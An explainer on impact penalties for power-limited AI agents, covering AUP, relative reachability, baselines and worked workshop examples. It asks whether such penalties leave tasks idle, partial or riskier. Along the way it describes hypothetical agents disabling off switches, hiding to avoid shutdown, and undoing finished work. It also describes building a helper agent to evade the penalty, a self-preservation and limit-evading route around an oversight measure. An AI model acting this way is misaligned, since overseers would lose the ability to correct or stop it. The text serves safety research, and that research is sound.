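# Do power-limited AI agents leave tasks half done? Impact penalties and task performance

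## What is a power-limited agent, and why might it be useless?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. A power-limited agent is one whose designers penalize or limit how much power it gains while it works. The idea comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep capable AI systems from doing serious harm. Designers cannot list everything they want an agent to leave alone, but an agent that never gains much power should be unable to do great damage, whatever its goal. The usual doubt is whether such an agent would still do its job.

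Suppose a workshop owner gives an agent an order for 100 paperclips. (The paperclip-making AI is a stock example that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2003.) The designers turn the order into a reward, a number that the agent tries to maximise and that imperfectly represents what the owner wants. Here it runs from 0 for no paperclips to 1 for the full order. A plan is a course of action from start to finish, such as switching on the machine, feeding in the wire and stopping at 100. The agent can also do nothing, an action that researchers call the no-op.

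Power here means an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals from its current situation. An agent with a bank account, spare computers and control of its own off switch has more power than an agent with one wire-bending machine, even if both only make paperclips.

### Why designers want to limit power

Many goals are easier to reach with more money, more computers and freedom from interference, so agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. For example, an agent that makes paperclips will finish more orders if nobody can switch it off. Alex Turner, a researcher, posted a detailed design for a power penalty on the forum LessWrong in 2018 under the name TurnTrout. He argues that unless an agent's goal is evil to begin with, the agent seems to have a reason to hurt people only where that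 makes it better able to achieve its goal. Removing the benefit of becoming more able would therefore remove the reason, without anyone having to explain human values to the machine.

Researchers disagree about how well this argument predicts the behaviour of real systems. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents an observer's ignorance of an agent's goals by drawing those goals at random, and treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one choice keeps open everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to take it. If a choice widens the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly does, the agent will almost surely take it, and will run at least a small risk to get it.

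Real choices are rarely that simple, because most actions close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent will favour. In his example, an agent facing four possible outcomes has two options. It can rule out any one outcome, leaving equal odds on the other three, or it can raise one outcome's probability to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. An agent that would be happy with anything except one bad outcome prefers to rule that outcome out, because it is then certain to be satisfied, rather than having a five-in-six chance. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers to raise that outcome's probability, which gives it a one-in-two chance rather than one in three. Predicting which option such agents will tend to choose therefore requires knowing something about what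 they want.

Tarsney therefore finds some truth in the argument but doubts that it predicts much, except for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Almost any goal would make that much power attractive. He takes no position on whether real AI systems will have goals that resemble random ones. He cites two philosophers who are more doubtful. Dmitri Gallow does not count power-seeking among the genuinely convergent goals, and David Thorstad thinks the existing mathematical theorems give little support to fears of catastrophe. If Tarsney is right, the case for a power limit is strongest for very capable agents with room to take over. For an agent that bends wire in a workshop, the same limit may prevent nothing, and then any work left undone because of it is a loss.

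### Reward minus a penalty

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is an early source of the proposal in machine learning. It discusses a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because the shortest route runs through it. The broken vase is a side effect, a change the agent causes that its task did not call for. Designers could subtract reward for broken vases, but an office contains too many such objects to list. A more general remedy is to penalise any change to the environment. The aim is to allow the robot some impact while making it prefer less disruptive ways of doing its job, or holding it to a limited impact budget.

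One of their suggestions, "Penalize Influence", is to penalize the robot for gaining the ability to do damage. They would rather the robot not bring its bucket of water into a room with delicate electronic equipment, even if it doesn't plan to spill or mop anything there. As a possible measure of influence, they considered empowerment, a quantity from information theory that captures how precisely an agent's actions can control the state it ends up in. They also saw flaws in this measure. A button that cuts the electricity to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. Worse, a robot under a naive empowerment penalty might smash a vase now to lose the option of smashing it later. Turner's attainable utility preservation (AUP), a later attempt at a better measure, gauges power by how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals.

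Whatever the measure, the penalty commonly enters the agent's calculation in the same way:

score = task reward − λ × impact

or, for a plan p,

S(p) = R(p) − λ · I(p).

R(p) is the reward the agent expects from the plan. I(p) is the plan's impact, meaning how much it changes things compared with a baseline. A power penalty measures impact as change in the agent's own power. The designers choose the penalty weight, λ (lambda), and a larger λ makes the agent more cautious. A penalty of this kind is soft, because enough reward can outweigh it.

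The baseline is usually what would happen after the no-op, so the no-op has an impact of zero. It can still do harm, as in Amodei and colleagues' example of a robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box. An idle paperclip agent scores 0 − 0 = 0. It has a reason to start work only if it finds a plan for which R(p) is greater than λ · I(p), and it picks the plan with the largest difference between the two.

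### What "useless" can mean

A penalised agent can let its owner down in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

It may do nothing. If every way of making paperclips scores below zero, the agent stays idle and the tray stays empty.

A power-limited agent may complete only part of its task. For example, it might make 60 of 100 paperclips and stop because the other 40 would add more penalty than reward.

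Or it may attempt the whole order and accept a lower chance of success. If the workshop machine jams beyond repair on one order in five, an agent with no penalty would buy a second machine, and perhaps a third in case the second jammed. A penalised agent may use only the machine it has and accept a success rate of 80%.

Average scores can hide the difference between partial work and a lower chance of finishing. An agent that always delivers 80 of the 100 paperclips ordered scores an average of 0.8 per order, and so does an agent that delivers all 100 four times out of five and nothing the fifth time. But a customer who needs a full box would get one most of the time from the second agent and never from the first. Some failures are also harder to notice than others. An owner would notice an idle agent on the first day, but might need dozens of orders to tell an 80% success rate from a 90%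 one.

In the comments under the TurnTrout post, Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who had worked on a rival measure, worried that Turner's measure might "cripple" the agent by pushing it towards worse solutions than safety requires. The measure penalises the agent for gaining ability as well as for losing it. Her example was a small simulated world with a button that shuts the agent down. The agent should leave the button alone if it carries a signal from a supervisor, but disable it and get on with the task if it is just an obstacle. A simple penalty on gaining ability makes the agent leave the button alone in both cases, even when it should disable it.

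An agent that does too little is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. When Turner asked other researchers for the *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, he first listed some of his own. One was that low-impact agents might be much harder to put to useful work. Another was the pressure on competing developers to cut corners on safety measures that add overhead. These worries reinforce each other, because an owner whose agent gets little done has an obvious reason to switch the penalty off.

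### The penalty that always costs too much

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made the sharpest version of the objection in the 2018 forum discussion. Turner had listed requirements for a good impact measure. Among other things, it should work with any goal and in any environment, not depend on knowing what humans value, penalize larger and less reversible changes more heavily, and give the agent no incentive to get around it.

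In Shah's counterexample, the agent's reward never exceeds 1, and every action except the no-op carries a penalty of 2. Any other action leaves the agent below zero, so it does nothing and stays at zero. The agent is harmless and useless, yet the penalty meets nearly every requirement on the list. Under the TurnTrout post, Shah gave the constant as 1.01 and named the one requirement he thought the penalty failed, "natural kind", which demands that a measure rest on a crisp and universal concept. Strictly speaking, the penalty also fails the requirement that it grow with the size of the change, but Shah counted that one as met because a penalty that prevents all changes also prevents large ones.

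Turner first answered that "natural kind" is a requirement like any other, though he was considering adding another to the list. Shah objected that whether a concept is natural is a matter of taste. He found "anything other than inaction counts as impact" more natural than Turner's own measure, even though that flat penalty is objectively bad. He wanted the list to say explicitly that the agent must be able to do things.

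Turner's later essays, which he wrote to fix the exposition in the 2018 post, in effect concede this. He treats an impact measure as a kind of distance, and says it should be easy to specify and should put catastrophes far away and reasonable plans nearby. The flat penalty fails the last requirement because it puts one paperclip as far away as a planet full of them. Some invented figures for the workshop, with λ set to 1, show the difference.

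| Plan | Expected reward | Graded impact | Score with graded impact | Score with flat cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the workshop machine | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −1.2 |
| Buy up factories and disable the off switch | 1 | 5 | −4 | −1 |

The agent runs the machine under the graded measure but does nothing under the flat one. Weakening the flat penalty would not help. If the designers cut it from 2 to 0.9, running the machine scores −0.1 and buying up the factories scores 0.1, so the agent switches from doing nothing to the plan they feared most. A flat penalty of any size subtracts the same amount from every active plan, so it never changes their order and cannot distinguish a modest plan from a dangerous one.

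Nobody proposes to use the flat penalty. Turner also objected that no one had yet named a goal that AUP made impossible to pursue at low impact. He argued that the method forbids certain ways of reaching a goal, which is a lesser flaw than ruling out the goal itself. For example, an agent that may not buy factories can still make paperclips.

Shah also described a less artificial way the agent could end up doing nothing. The 2018 design measures impact in units set by some mild reference action. Suppose people have come to accept that action, but anything else the agent does makes them slightly more likely to turn the agent off. Being turned off would change what the agent can achieve, so every other action would carry a penalty, and the agent might never take any of them. Turner agreed that this could make the design too restrictive, but said he did not yet know.

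More generally, Shah thinks it is hard for any impact measure to be objective (independent of human values), prevent every catastrophic plan and let the agent do useful work, all at once. He did not claim to have proved it. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna credited Shah with the point and said that a measure that takes no account of human values probably cannot be useful in the way its designers want. The host, Daniel Filan, had asked her about a hurricane that somebody deliberately steers into a major city. He suggested that this may differ from a change nobody minds only because people care about the city.

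Turner answers that the penalty need not contain all the information about what people want, because the task reward contains some of it. A reward for paperclips is a poor summary of human values, but it indicates that the agent's owner would like paperclips. An agent that weighs this reward against a well-graded power penalty should still prefer plans that make some.

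## How is an agent's power measured and penalised?

To set the size of a penalty, designers need to measure how much an action changes the agent's power. AUP does this by measuring the change in how well the agent could do other jobs. An agent that picks up the keys to a whole building could do better at almost any job, and one that locks itself in a cupboard could do worse. Either change affects jobs that have nothing to do with paperclips, so the designers can detect it without knowing which jobs will matter to them later. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) turned Turner's 2018 proposal into a short formula for agents that learn by trial and error.

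### From other goals to a penalty

The designers first choose these other jobs, called auxiliary goals. Each goal is a rule that assigns a reward to every situation the agent could be in. The goals don't have to be ones that anyone wants, and Turner and colleagues made theirs at random, drawing a number between 0 and 1 for every possible state of a small simulated world. By default they used 30 goals at a time. They did not assume that the set included the goal the designers would have written if they had thought of everything.

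Random goals can work because ability tends to carry over from one goal to another. An agent that destroys itself can't achieve any of them, and an agent that becomes faster gets better at most. On AXRP, Turner said that when he wrote the paper he had this intuition but no formal explanation. He began his later mathematical work on power-seeking to find one.

The choice of auxiliary goals still matters. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, pointed out that goals about the position of every air molecule would be a poor guide to anything people care about, and suggested temperature and pressure instead. Turner preferred goals written in the same terms as the agent's own task to either of these. He and his co-authors imagined training a factory robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. Those three skills would serve as its auxiliary goals when it moved on to a more ambitious job.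 The robot would then be penalised for breaking vases, making a mess or tampering with the equipment, even though nobody had listed those acts as forbidden.

Next, the agent estimates how well it could do at each auxiliary goal after the action it is considering and after a no-op. These estimates are called Q-values. An action's Q-value for a goal is the total reward the agent can expect on that goal if it takes the action now and then pursues the goal as well as it can. Later rewards usually count for slightly less. The agent updates its estimates for every auxiliary goal whenever it acts and sees the result, so it can learn these values without pursuing the goals.

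For each goal, the agent takes the difference between the two Q-values and ignores whether it is a gain or a loss. It adds up the differences, divides the total by a scale, multiplies by the penalty weight λ and subtracts the result from the task reward:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here, s is the agent's current situation, a is the action, ∅ is the no-op, and Qᵢ is the Q-value for auxiliary goal i. The formula scores one action at a time, and the agent looks for the course of action with the highest total score.

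The penalty is divided by a scale because units of reward are arbitrary. If the designers marked every auxiliary goal out of 100 instead of out of 1, each difference would be 100 times larger, but so would the scale, and the penalty would stay the same. The scale shown is the agent's total ability after a no-op, so impact is a proportion of that ability. An action that removes all the agent's abilities has an impact of 1, which is the maximum for losses. Gains have no maximum, and an action that triples every ability has an impact of 2. Designers can also use the impact of a mild reference action as the scale, as in the 2018 design. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as how strongly the designers suspect that the task reward is wrong.

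Suppose the paperclip agent has two auxiliary goals, stacking boxes and polishing the floor. After a no-op it could earn 10 on the first and 6 on the second, so the scale is 16. It can take a master key that opens the storerooms and fill its whole order for a reward of 1, or it can run one batch with the wire it has for a reward of 0.8. The key would give it access to more boxes and better polish, raising the two Q-values to 14 and 9. The batch would leave one more box to stack and some scraps of wire on the floor, changing the Q-values to 10.5 and 5.5.

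| Action | Boxes | Floor | Total change | Impact | Reward | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the master key | 14 | 9 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/16 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Run one batch | 10.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 1/16 | 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

The agent takes the key when λ is 0.2 and runs the batch when λ is 1. The two plans score equally when 0.8 − λ/16 = 1 − 7λ/16, which gives a λ of about 0.53. Between that value and 12.8, running the batch scores highest. At 12.8 its penalty cancels its reward, so the agent does no better than by doing nothing. AUP can separate the two plans, unlike Shah's flat penalty, because it penalises taking the key seven times as much as running the batch.

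### Why losses of ability count too

Penalising an agent for losing power may seem odd if the danger is that it has too much. In the example, half of the batch's penalty comes from such a loss, because wire scraps make the floor harder to polish.

Turner and colleagues had a second purpose, which was to preserve the agent's ability to pursue the right goal after designers correct its reward. They describe reward design as a game with several rounds, in which designers give the agent a reward, watch what it does and correct the reward when something goes wrong. A correction comes too late if the agent has already destroyed what the right goal required. For example, a factory robot might break an expensive machine that makes several kinds of widget, and correcting the reward would not restore the machine. A loss of ability across many unrelated goals is a warning that the agent may also have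 lost the ability to pursue the right one.

Filan asked why AUP measures the robot's loss when the owner is the one who misses the vase. Turner said convenience was a big part of the reason. Designers know which actions a robot can take, but he does not know how to measure everything a person could do. The robot's ability is a reasonable substitute as long as people can still redirect it, because they can then have it do whatever it still can. The substitute is inexact, since a robot might make more cups of coffee a minute than its owner could, and such a gain is a poor measure of the owner's situation.

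A penalty that counted only losses would not penalise the agent for taking the master key, since the key makes it better at both auxiliary goals. It would still penalise the batch slightly because of the scraps, so no value of λ could make the batch score higher than the key. The same flaw is more serious when the agent has an off switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, hiding somewhere in the factory raises the agent's ability at every goal compared with being off, so a penalty on losses alone gives it no reason to stay where people can find it.

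If the penalty counted only gains, the workshop agent would behave much as before. The penalty for the key would stay the same and the penalty for the batch would halve, which would move the crossover from about 0.53 to 0.49. But the agent could ruin the polishing machine, or burn the boxes to keep warm, without penalty. Turner later accepted a gains-only penalty for a variant of AUP that measures the agent's ability at its own task.

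### Relative reachability

The main rival to AUP, proposed by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. A state's reachability is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and somewhere in between if it needs several steps. They measure an action's impact by comparing each state's reachability after the action with its reachability in the baseline, counting only the decreases, and averaging them over all states.

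Older methods checked only whether the agent could return to one particular state, usually its starting state. They give any irreversible change the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases is penalised no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues show the problem with a small world in which a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it will stay permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. Neither push can be undone exactly, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it, so the older measure gives both the maximum penalty. Relative reachability penalises the push into the corner more, because it makes every arrangement with the box anywhere else unreachable.

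Under certain conditions, AUP can reproduce relative reachability by using one auxiliary goal for each state and rewarding the agent for being there. In practice, relative reachability requires calculating a figure for every pair of states, or 100 million for a world with 10,000 states, while AUP requires Q-values only for the goals the designers chose. Designers can decide separately whether either measure counts gains. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of the two papers for DeepMind's safety research blog, likewise treats this as a separate decision and compares penalties on decreases with penalties on all differences. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to do as well as AUP in their test worlds if it counted gains and used the same baseline.

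### Compared with what?

The baseline described so far is a no-op at the moment of acting. Researchers first tried two simpler baselines, but both gave the agent incentives to behave strangely.

One baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began work. The world also changes by itself, so an agent with this baseline is penalised for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a tiny simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it arrives. The agent only has to reach a certain square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. But once the customer has eaten the sushi, the agent can never return to a world with sushi in it, so it takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. Both AUP and relative reachability produce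 this interference with the starting-state baseline.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. This baseline solves the sushi problem, because the customer would have eaten the dish anyway. It also makes the agent undo its own work, which researchers call offsetting.

In the standard example, a belt carries a vase towards a drop, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so every step that it stays whole departs from the baseline and is penalised. Suppose the rescue earns 1 and the penalty is 0.1 for each step with an intact vase. Over the next 20 steps, an agent that leaves the vase safe loses 2 and finishes on −1. An agent that collects the reward, puts the vase back on the belt and lets it fall might be penalised for only two steps and finish on 0.8. If it could not put the vase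 back, it would do better to leave the vase alone from the start and score 0. This baseline can therefore lead an agent to undo its finished work or never start the task.

An agent that cures a patient of a fatal cancer can also reduce its penalty by killing him, because he would have died under the inaction baseline. Filan made the same point on a larger scale, saying that nobody wants a machine that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have.

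It is hard to write a task reward that prevents offsetting, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. Designers usually reward the completion of a task, such as lifting the vase off the belt. The consequences that made the task worth doing, such as having a vase afterwards, are too numerous to list, so most of them are subject to the penalty but earn no reward. In 2020, Krakovna proposed continuing to reward the agent in every state where the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also make the agent ignore harm it does after finishing. Some tasks also have no clear point of completion, and an agent that earns reward for as long as its work stands has a new reason to avoid shutdown.

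### The stepwise baseline and its price

Turner and colleagues addressed this with the stepwise inaction baseline, which the AUP formula uses. At each step, the agent compares acting now with doing nothing now, given everything it has already done. Lifting the vase incurs a single penalty of 0.1, at the moment the agent collects its reward, and leaves it with 0.9. From then on, doing nothing means that the vase stays where it is, so the agent receives no further penalty. Putting the vase back would be a new change and would incur another penalty of 0.1. The cured patient is also safe, because once he is well, doing nothing leaves him alive and killing him would be a large impact.

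This baseline also accounts for people's responses to the agent. If the agent does something its owner dislikes and she moves to correct it, her correction is part of what would happen if the agent did nothing, so the agent is penalised for resisting it.

But a comparison that looks only one step ahead can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase *on* a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, so the action looks nearly harmless. By the time the vase breaks, the new baseline already includes the belt and the fall, and the agent's actions at that point aren't to blame.

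In a numerical example from Turner and colleagues, an agent will shut down unless it disables its off switch within its first two steps. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step on which the agent is still running, so with the discount used in their experiments, running indefinitely is worth 250. Disabling the switch determines whether the agent keeps running, so the penalty for it should be about 250 before any scaling. The one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, because Q-values are calculated as if the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal as well as it can from then on. After a no-op on the first step, the agent can still disable the switch on the second, so the no-op is worth 249.

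The usual fix is a rollout, in which the agent predicts what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for some time, and compares that with doing nothing throughout. The agent is still running in one prediction and off in the other, so the penalty appears in full. Turner and colleagues compare the two predictions at a single later moment, so they can miss anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later moments, giving nearer ones more weight.

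Rollouts create a new problem, which Krakovna illustrated with an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the hall. The rollout for opening the door includes the broken vase, so the agent is penalised immediately, even if it intends to close the door behind it. Once outside, the agent compares closing the door with doing nothing. Closing the door would save a vase that would otherwise break, so it counts as an impact and adds a further penalty. The agent therefore leaves the door open.

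An agent with the inaction baseline would close the door and would also put the rescued vase back on the belt, because both acts bring the world closer to what would have happened without the agent. Designers want the agent to undo its side effects but leave in place the results they asked for. Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, presented this problem as a choice between good properties that existing baselines could not combine.

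Filan suggested to Turner two ways of drawing that line. An agent could offset the effects of wind, for example, but not what people do in response to its work. Or it could offset only the steps it took along the way, such as opening a door, but not the result, such as a cured patient. Lindner and colleagues sort the examples by the second rule but still call offsetting an unsolved problem that needs a new baseline. Turner thought either rule might do for practical purposes, but he expected both to get messy in general, with odd cases that an agent could exploit.

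All this assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is usually true for a cleaning robot. Lindner and colleagues point out that for a car on a motorway, doing nothing probably means a crash. The stepwise baseline then compares every steering action with a crash, so keeping the car on the road would count as a huge gain in ability. Designers could replace the no-op with a policy that experts know to be safe, such as slowing down and pulling over, but writing such a policy takes time and is not always feasible. Turner suggested on AXRP that a good no-op is one that leaves the agent able to pursue whatever goal people give it next. For very simple worlds, he considered comparing each action with whichever one would keep the most options open, but conceded that this would bring back the interference on the sushi belt.

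### Handing power to a helper

AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who had designed his own impact measures, argued that this leaves a way round the penalty. In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, he writes that the agent can in many circumstances build a second agent, which can then become very powerful and remake the world to suit the original task, without either step triggering the penalty. In the workshop, the paperclip agent would be penalised for holding the master key. If it built a helper that held the key and kept the first agent's abilities at their old level, the measured impact could stay close to zero while the helper emptied the storerooms.

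Turner replied that his 2018 design already contained a check against such plans. The check heavily penalises any action that does not serve the agent's own goal better than doing nothing would, and building a device to get round the impact penalty makes no paperclips. Armstrong answered that the check would also punish genuine caution, because any plan that gives up some paperclips to be careful contains small steps that reduce the number of paperclips.

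Turner then tried measuring the agent's ability at its own task, because this is the ability an agent seeks power to improve. Armstrong found that the helper got past this version too. He concluded that the underlying problem is an agent that can restrict its own future actions, because it can then change what the measure records without giving up any real influence. Turner basically agreed, but did not think the objection was fatal. He wrote that critics had declared AUP a failure before, and each time the fault was in a design choice he could fix. He accepted that none of his other fixes had solved this problem, and that this was some evidence that it was harder.

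The objection applies only to agents that can build a helper. A program that moves boxes around a grid cannot, but the loophole matters for very capable agents, which gave designers the strongest reason to limit power. By 2021 Turner had become more doubtful about those agents, and told Filan he was leaning towards thinking there was no clean way to stop them from wanting power by adjusting the quantity they maximise.

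Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses an extended form of AUP as one safeguard among several. It gives an agent five separate objectives: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, keeping its impact low (the AUP objective) and doing its task. The weights on these objectives differ so much that success at the task cannot make up for failing at the others.

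## Does a power penalty make an agent stop halfway?

An agent with a soft penalty on power stops partway through a job only if the later work brings less reward for the power it takes than the earlier work does. If the job is making paperclips, this can happen because each extra paperclip brings less reward than the one before, or because the last ones take more power to make. Otherwise the agent does the whole job or none of it. A few small models illustrate why, using invented numbers rather than published results.

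### All, half or nothing

Let x be the share of the order that the agent completes, from 0 to 1. In the simplest case, reward and impact both grow in step with the work, so completing a share x brings a reward of x and a penalty of λx:

S(x) = x − λx = (1 − λ)x

If λ is below 1, every paperclip adds more reward than penalty and the agent makes all 100. If λ is above 1, every paperclip lowers the score and the agent makes none. No value of λ makes 60 the best number to stop at. (When λ is exactly 1, every amount of work scores zero and the agent has no reason to prefer one over another.)

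Now suppose the first paperclips matter most to the owner, and the reward is 2x − x². The first half of the order brings 0.75 and the second half only 0.25. As the agent works, reward arrives at a rate of 2 − 2x, which falls from 2 at the start to 0 at the end. The penalty still grows at a steady rate of λ. The agent stops where the two rates meet:

2 − 2x = λ, so x = 1 − λ/2

At λ = 1 the agent stops after making 50 paperclips, having collected three-quarters of the reward. It does more of the work when λ is lower, but in this model any penalty leaves some of the work undone, because the last part of the job brings almost no reward.

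Impact can also come all at once. The agent might need control of the workshop's machine before it can make anything, and after that, making 100 paperclips takes no more power than making one. The penalty is then λ for any amount of work, so an agent that starts does best by finishing. With either of the reward curves above, the agent does the whole job if λ is below 1 and none of it if λ is above 1.

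| Share of the order completed | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and impact grow steadily | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Reward tails off, impact grows steadily | 95% | 75% | 55% | 25% |
| All the impact comes at the start | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

In the master key example, the impact came late. Every paperclip was worth the same, but the last fifth of the order took far more power than the rest. With a large enough λ, the agent left the key alone, and the customer received fewer paperclips than ordered.

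An owner who has no use for a partial order can rule out this outcome by rewarding the agent only for a full box. The agent then gets no reward for 99 paperclips, so it either makes 100 or doesn't start. But the reward depends on a full box arriving, and the agent still decides how hard to try to make sure that one does.

### Settling for a chance of success

Much of what an agent could do with extra power would protect it against failure. It could buy a spare machine, store more wire than it expects to use, or run a second copy of itself in case the first one crashes. On an ordinary day, none of these produces more paperclips, but each makes a failed order less likely.

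Let r be the amount of precaution the agent takes, and let its chance of success be 1 − e^(−r), where e is about 2.718. With no precautions the job always fails, and each additional 0.69 of precaution halves the chance of failure. If success is worth 1 and precautions carry a penalty of λr, the score is

S(r) = 1 − e^(−r) − λr

Adding precautions raises the chance of success at a rate of e^(−r) and the penalty at a rate of λ. The agent stops adding precautions when these rates are equal. Since e^(−r) is also the chance of failure, the agent settles for a success probability of 1 − λ.

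For λ = 0.1, the agent stops at a 90% chance of success. Halving the chance of failure adds about 0.07 to the penalty, so the agent will reduce that chance from 20% to 10%, which adds 0.10 to the expected reward, but not from 10% to 5%, which adds only 0.05. At λ = 0.01, the agent would continue until it reached 99%. At λ = 1 or above, it takes no precautions and the order fails.

The neat match between λ and the failure rate depends on the curve, but the same reasoning applies when the agent must choose a whole number of spare machines. The workshop machine jams on one order in five. If spares jam independently and equally often, one spare raises the success rate from 80% to 96%, and a second raises it to 99.2%. Suppose each spare has an impact of 0.1. The first adds 0.16 to the expected reward, so the agent buys it if λ is below 1.6. The second adds only 0.032, so the agent buys it only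 if λ is below 0.32. At λ = 1, the agent has one spare and fails to deliver one order in 25.

Many precautions give an agent hardly any extra power. The agent can oil the machine, measure the wire twice and count the paperclips before shipping them, and still be little better at anything else. A power penalty therefore gives it almost no reason to skip such precautions.

An agent with a power penalty gives up the precautions that would make it harder to stop, such as guarding its off switch. An agent that accepts a 4% chance of failure may also accept a small chance that somebody switches it off. Designers want the agent to skip these precautions, even though it then fills fewer orders on average.

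### A penalty on power, not on effort

Turner answers the worry about idleness by starting from the same distinction. In the essays that followed his 2018 post, he imagines an agent that makes paperclips under a penalty for changing its own power. He expects it to reject building lots of factories, copying itself, and doing nothing, and instead to "narrowly improve paperclip production efficiency". Factories and copies would help with almost any goal, so they carry a large penalty. Doing nothing earns no reward. A better way to bend wire earns reward and carries only a small penalty, because it is of little use for anything else.

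The TurnTrout post had already compared improving one algorithm for the job at hand with inventing powerful algorithms that work on many problems. The narrow improvement has far less effect on the agent's ability to achieve most goals. A commenter there noted that the ideal action under AUP helps with the agent's task and is useless for every other goal, so if λ makes the penalty strong enough to rule out even that action, no action is worth taking.

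Such an ideal action may not exist, however. The post includes a theorem that Turner called "no free attainable utility". If an action changes how well the agent can do at its own goal, compared with the no-op, then it also changes how well the agent could do at some other goal. Another commenter found the proof unclear but noted that a suitable second goal is easy to construct by hand. So if the penalty covers every possible goal, an agent can never make progress without incurring some penalty. The theorem gives no minimum for that penalty, which could be tiny.

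In the models above, where the agent stops depends on how much impact finishing the task has. In the example with the master key, running one batch had an impact of 1/16. If the agent could complete a whole order for the same impact, spread evenly over the work, the penalty for completing a share x would be λx/16. Where reward grows steadily, the agent then finishes the order for any λ below 16. Where reward tails off, it stops at a share of 1 − λ/32, so at λ = 1 it makes about 97 paperclips instead of 50. Turner's argument holds up well when finishing takes little extra power. It gets weaker as the job requires more power. For example, filling an order for ten million paperclips by Friday may require control of the factories.

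Turner gave a second reason to expect useful work. If the agent hasn't gained power over its owners, they can switch it off when they dislike what it is doing. Being switched off would be a large loss of power, so the penalty pushes the agent towards plans its owners will tolerate. This incentive can improve the agent's choice among active plans, but it can't make an idle agent act, because under the stepwise baseline an agent that does nothing until someone switches it off incurs no penalty.

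### Penalising ability at the task itself

The argument about narrow improvement relies on measuring power through other goals, called auxiliary goals. Turner later dropped them because agents far more intelligent than people might find a way to gain power without changing the measurement. If survival were the only auxiliary goal, for example, the agent could build a device that limits its lifespan whenever it acts as though survival were its aim. Its measured ability to survive would then stay the same, however much power it gained for making paperclips.

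His remedy was to measure the agent's ability at its own task, the version that Armstrong's helper later got round. Turner reasoned that an agent cannot become better at making paperclips without becoming better at making paperclips. The plain form of the penalty is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|

where Q is now the Q-value for the task itself.

Turner saw several faults in this form. A Q-value includes the reward that the action brings immediately, so the agent would incur a penalty simply for earning its reward. He therefore compared only the reward the agent could expect afterwards. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, noted that this change is safe only if it is safe for the agent to take whatever reward is within reach. Turner also stopped penalising losses of ability. Careful plans often leave an agent with less reward still to collect, and he saw no reason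 to discourage such plans when there were no auxiliary goals to protect.

The remaining fault was the scale. Turner had been dividing the penalty by the agent's ability after a no-op, which shrinks the penalty as the agent becomes more powerful. He thought the last gains were the ones to fear. An agent might go from 0.5 to 0.9 of the best possible result by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but going from 0.9 to 0.99 probably involves taking power away from people. So he divided instead by how much the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step. The final formula is

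R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × max(E[V(s′) | a] − E[V(s′) | ∅], 0) ÷ (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from situation s if it pursues the task as well as it can, ignoring the penalty. s′ is the situation one step later, and E is the average over that step's possible outcomes. The max keeps gains and replaces losses with zero. If the divisor is zero, doing nothing is already the best way to pursue the task, and Turner has the agent do nothing. With this divisor, the penalty stays close to λ whenever the agent follows the best plan for its task, even if each step changes its ability only slightly.

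The change of measure is awkward for Turner's own example of a better wire-bending method. With auxiliary goals, the method carries a small penalty because it helps with little else, but when the task itself is the measure, the method is exactly the kind of gain that the penalty targets.

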